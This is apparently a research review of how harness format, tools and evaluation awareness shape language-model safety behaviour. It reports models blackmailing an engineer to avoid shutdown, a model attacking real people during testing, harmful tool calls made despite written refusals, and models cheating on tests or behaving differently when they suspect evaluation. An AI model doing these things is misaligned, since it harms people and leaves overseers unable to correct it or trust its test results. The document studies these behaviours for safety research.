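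A model's text and tool calls can conflict within one reply. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave open-weight models plain harmful requests and let them decide whether to call a tool. In 33.6% of the cases where a model made the harmful call, it also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn. The model evidently produced the refusal it had learned for chat, but this didn't prevent the call. A harness that executes every valid call would run it despite the refusal.

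A much stronger model showed a similar mismatch during a real security incident. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A questionnaire would therefore have recorded the correct answer about harm without revealing the attack. The model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

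A harness alone usually had little effect on average safety scores in a large preregistered study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). The study tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, both directly and through three harnesses. The ReAct and multi-agent harnesses each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the preregistered margin of 2 points. The third harness, which split each question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

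The averages hide opposite changes in individual models. Under the question-splitting harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. More importantly, the study tested only how models answer questions, not whether those answers match what the models do with tools. It does show that a harness can leave answers nearly unchanged when the question reaches the model intact.

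### Safety training without tools

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend their argument from testing to training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, rewards a model for replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate more highly. During RLHF, the model usually gives one reply to a short prompt and has no tools.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A developer who relied only on the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked. The result shows that safe behaviour in chat can fail to carry over to agentic tasks, but not how often this happens in ordinary models, since this model was already misaligned before RLHF.

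Anthropic later found a gap of this kind in its own products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the environments that trained Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tool calls. The resulting models sometimes took extreme actions in fictional agentic tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a lack of agentic safety training, rather than another part of training rewarding such behavior, and that the models had therefore fallen back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

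To test whether more varied training helps, Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments with harmful requests and added definitions of tools that the model never needed. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied, but left the users' messages unchanged. With some of these environments in the mix, the model improved faster on tests that offered it a chance to misbehave, a benefit they describe as small but significant. The original environments never included tools, so a model that refused only when it had no tools would have earned full reward. That policy would have been less successful in the new environments. However, the system prompts also changed, and some gave the model reasons to comply with the harmful request, so the benefit may have come from harder prompts.

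Another of their experiments shows that safety training doesn't need to match the test's format. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior for Claude Sonnet 4 on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Approximate size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
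| The same kind of scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

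Chat training can therefore transfer to agents, at least when it covers the relevant kind of dilemma and explains the reasons for acting well. Standard RLHF may have failed in the earlier paper as much because of what the chats contained as because of their format. Testing this would require the same advice in both formats, since the advice data differed from the scenarios in subject and reasoning as well as in format.

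In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the system prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that a different name detaches the model from the character it learned in safety training. Companies that build products on a model often give the assistant a new name, so a safety test under the original name may miss this effect.

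Results from smaller models are mixed on whether simple refusals carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal replies, none of which involved tools. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls on 296 new requests and still made the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%, so part of the reduction came from using the tool less in general. These results come from a single training run per version.

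### Misbehavior that depends on the format

Experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code, test the effect of format more directly. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, noticed that their models gave more misaligned answers when a question resembled a coding task. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats, then asked them general questions, such as what they would wish for. They asked each question both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to fill in a code template with its answer as a Python string.

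| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A standard test would have passed every one of these models, partly because of how their training data were arranged. All the insecure code came in coding prompts and all the good behavior came in ordinary chats, so the format perfectly predicted which behavior was rewarded. Harness features that always vary together create the same ambiguity. A developer who does all safety training in chat and all competence training with tools would also make the format predict the objective, though the behavior trained with tools would be less extreme than writing insecure code.

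The Python prompt changes more than the format, since its template contains the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", which may bring code to mind. A cleaner case comes from a dataset that combines about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless questions about personal details, whose answers match Hitler's biography. Only the 90 questions tell the model to put its answer between a pair of tags, which have no other connection to the answers. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the prompt asked for the tags, but normally identified as ChatGPT when it didn't.

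In one experiment, the effect of later chat training did carry over to the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful chats. With the Python prompt, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Training on the chats afterward may work better than mixing them with the code, but the experiments don't match the amounts of data closely enough to be sure.

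The source of the training text also affects how wide a range of prompts can trigger the trained behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under one fixed system prompt. When another model had written the answers, that prompt later brought out misaligned replies to general questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts brought out no misaligned replies. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so it might narrow the range of triggers too. However, training on self-written answers didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B.

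Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data instead of the test. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content as similar as they could. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Training data written as advice, which resembles the test questions more closely, caused more misalignment than data written as code.

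In a Qwen model, the internal directions that distinguish misaligned from aligned replies were more similar when learned from data that shared a format than from data that shared a subject. The direction learned from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with one learned from statements of unpopular tastes in the same conversational style, but only 0.46 with one learned from the same medical content written as code.

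The lower rate after training on code could mean that the model learned less misalignment, or that it learned misalignment that appears mainly in code. Dubiński and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. Training a separate model on each version and testing both models in both formats would distinguish the two explanations.

### Harness features as signs of a test

Safety tests often reuse the same harness, with features such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a particular set of tools. If a model recognizes these features, its behavior in tests may not predict its behavior elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often state that they are being evaluated and speculate about what the test is for. These statements alone don't show which features made the models suspicious.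 The cause could be the scenario rather than the harness, since an unguarded opportunity to do harm is suspicious in any format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its purpose. The study used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to label prompts as tests or ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova also rewrote user requests in a benchmark format and added test questions in a conversational style. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labeled as tests in Llama-3.1-8B.

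| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The second probe seems to detect purpose regardless of format, but its conversational tests all came from one dataset, so it may have learned to recognize that dataset instead.

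The experiment shows that fixed formatting clearly affects the model's internal state, but not that this effect changes how the model acts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that larger models rely less on format and more on context to recognise an evaluation. If so, making the situation more believable would help more with the strongest models than making the layout more realistic.

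Recognizing a test also doesn't affect behavior predictably. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when they suspect a test. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved results when the description was correct and lowered them when it was wrong.

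peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from one added sentence, which told the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. In an environment that tempted the model to cheat, the sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The sentence also hints at what the test measures, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the finding tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

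Anthropic reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a choice Mythos made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

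None of these studies changes one feature of an agent's harness at a time and measures both the agent's suspicion that it is being tested and its behavior. Researchers could run the same tasks repeatedly, each time replacing one feature, such as the tool names or file layout, with its equivalent from a real product. If suspicion fell but behavior stayed the same, the original feature would have made the agent suspect a test without making it behave better.

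### A cue or a goal

The experiments with Python strings and answer tags show that a format can trigger harmful behaviour. The difference between refusals in chat and in tool calls shows that restraint can also depend on the format, although tools change what a model can do as well as how it writes. These results are evidence that formats act as cues, but no study described here shows that a harness feature became a proxy goal, as reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun.

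Models that cheat on tests come closest to pursuing an incidental feature of the harness, because they seem to pursue a passing score instead of the work it represents. But the score isn't incidental, because reinforcement learning rewards it. The formatting experiments couldn't have revealed a proxy goal, because the prompt supplied the format and the model had no opportunity to seek it out.

A suitable test would let the agent produce the feature itself. Suppose a training harness prints "policy check passed" after every safe action and at no other time. In a new harness, the agent could also print the line by running a trivial command, whether or not its real action was safe. If the agent were merely less careful when the line was missing, the line would be a cue. If it used turns to print the line and then continued with an unsafe action, the line would look much more like a goal. To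 rule out a misunderstanding, the researchers would have to tell the agent that the line no longer meant anything and see whether the agent still printed it.
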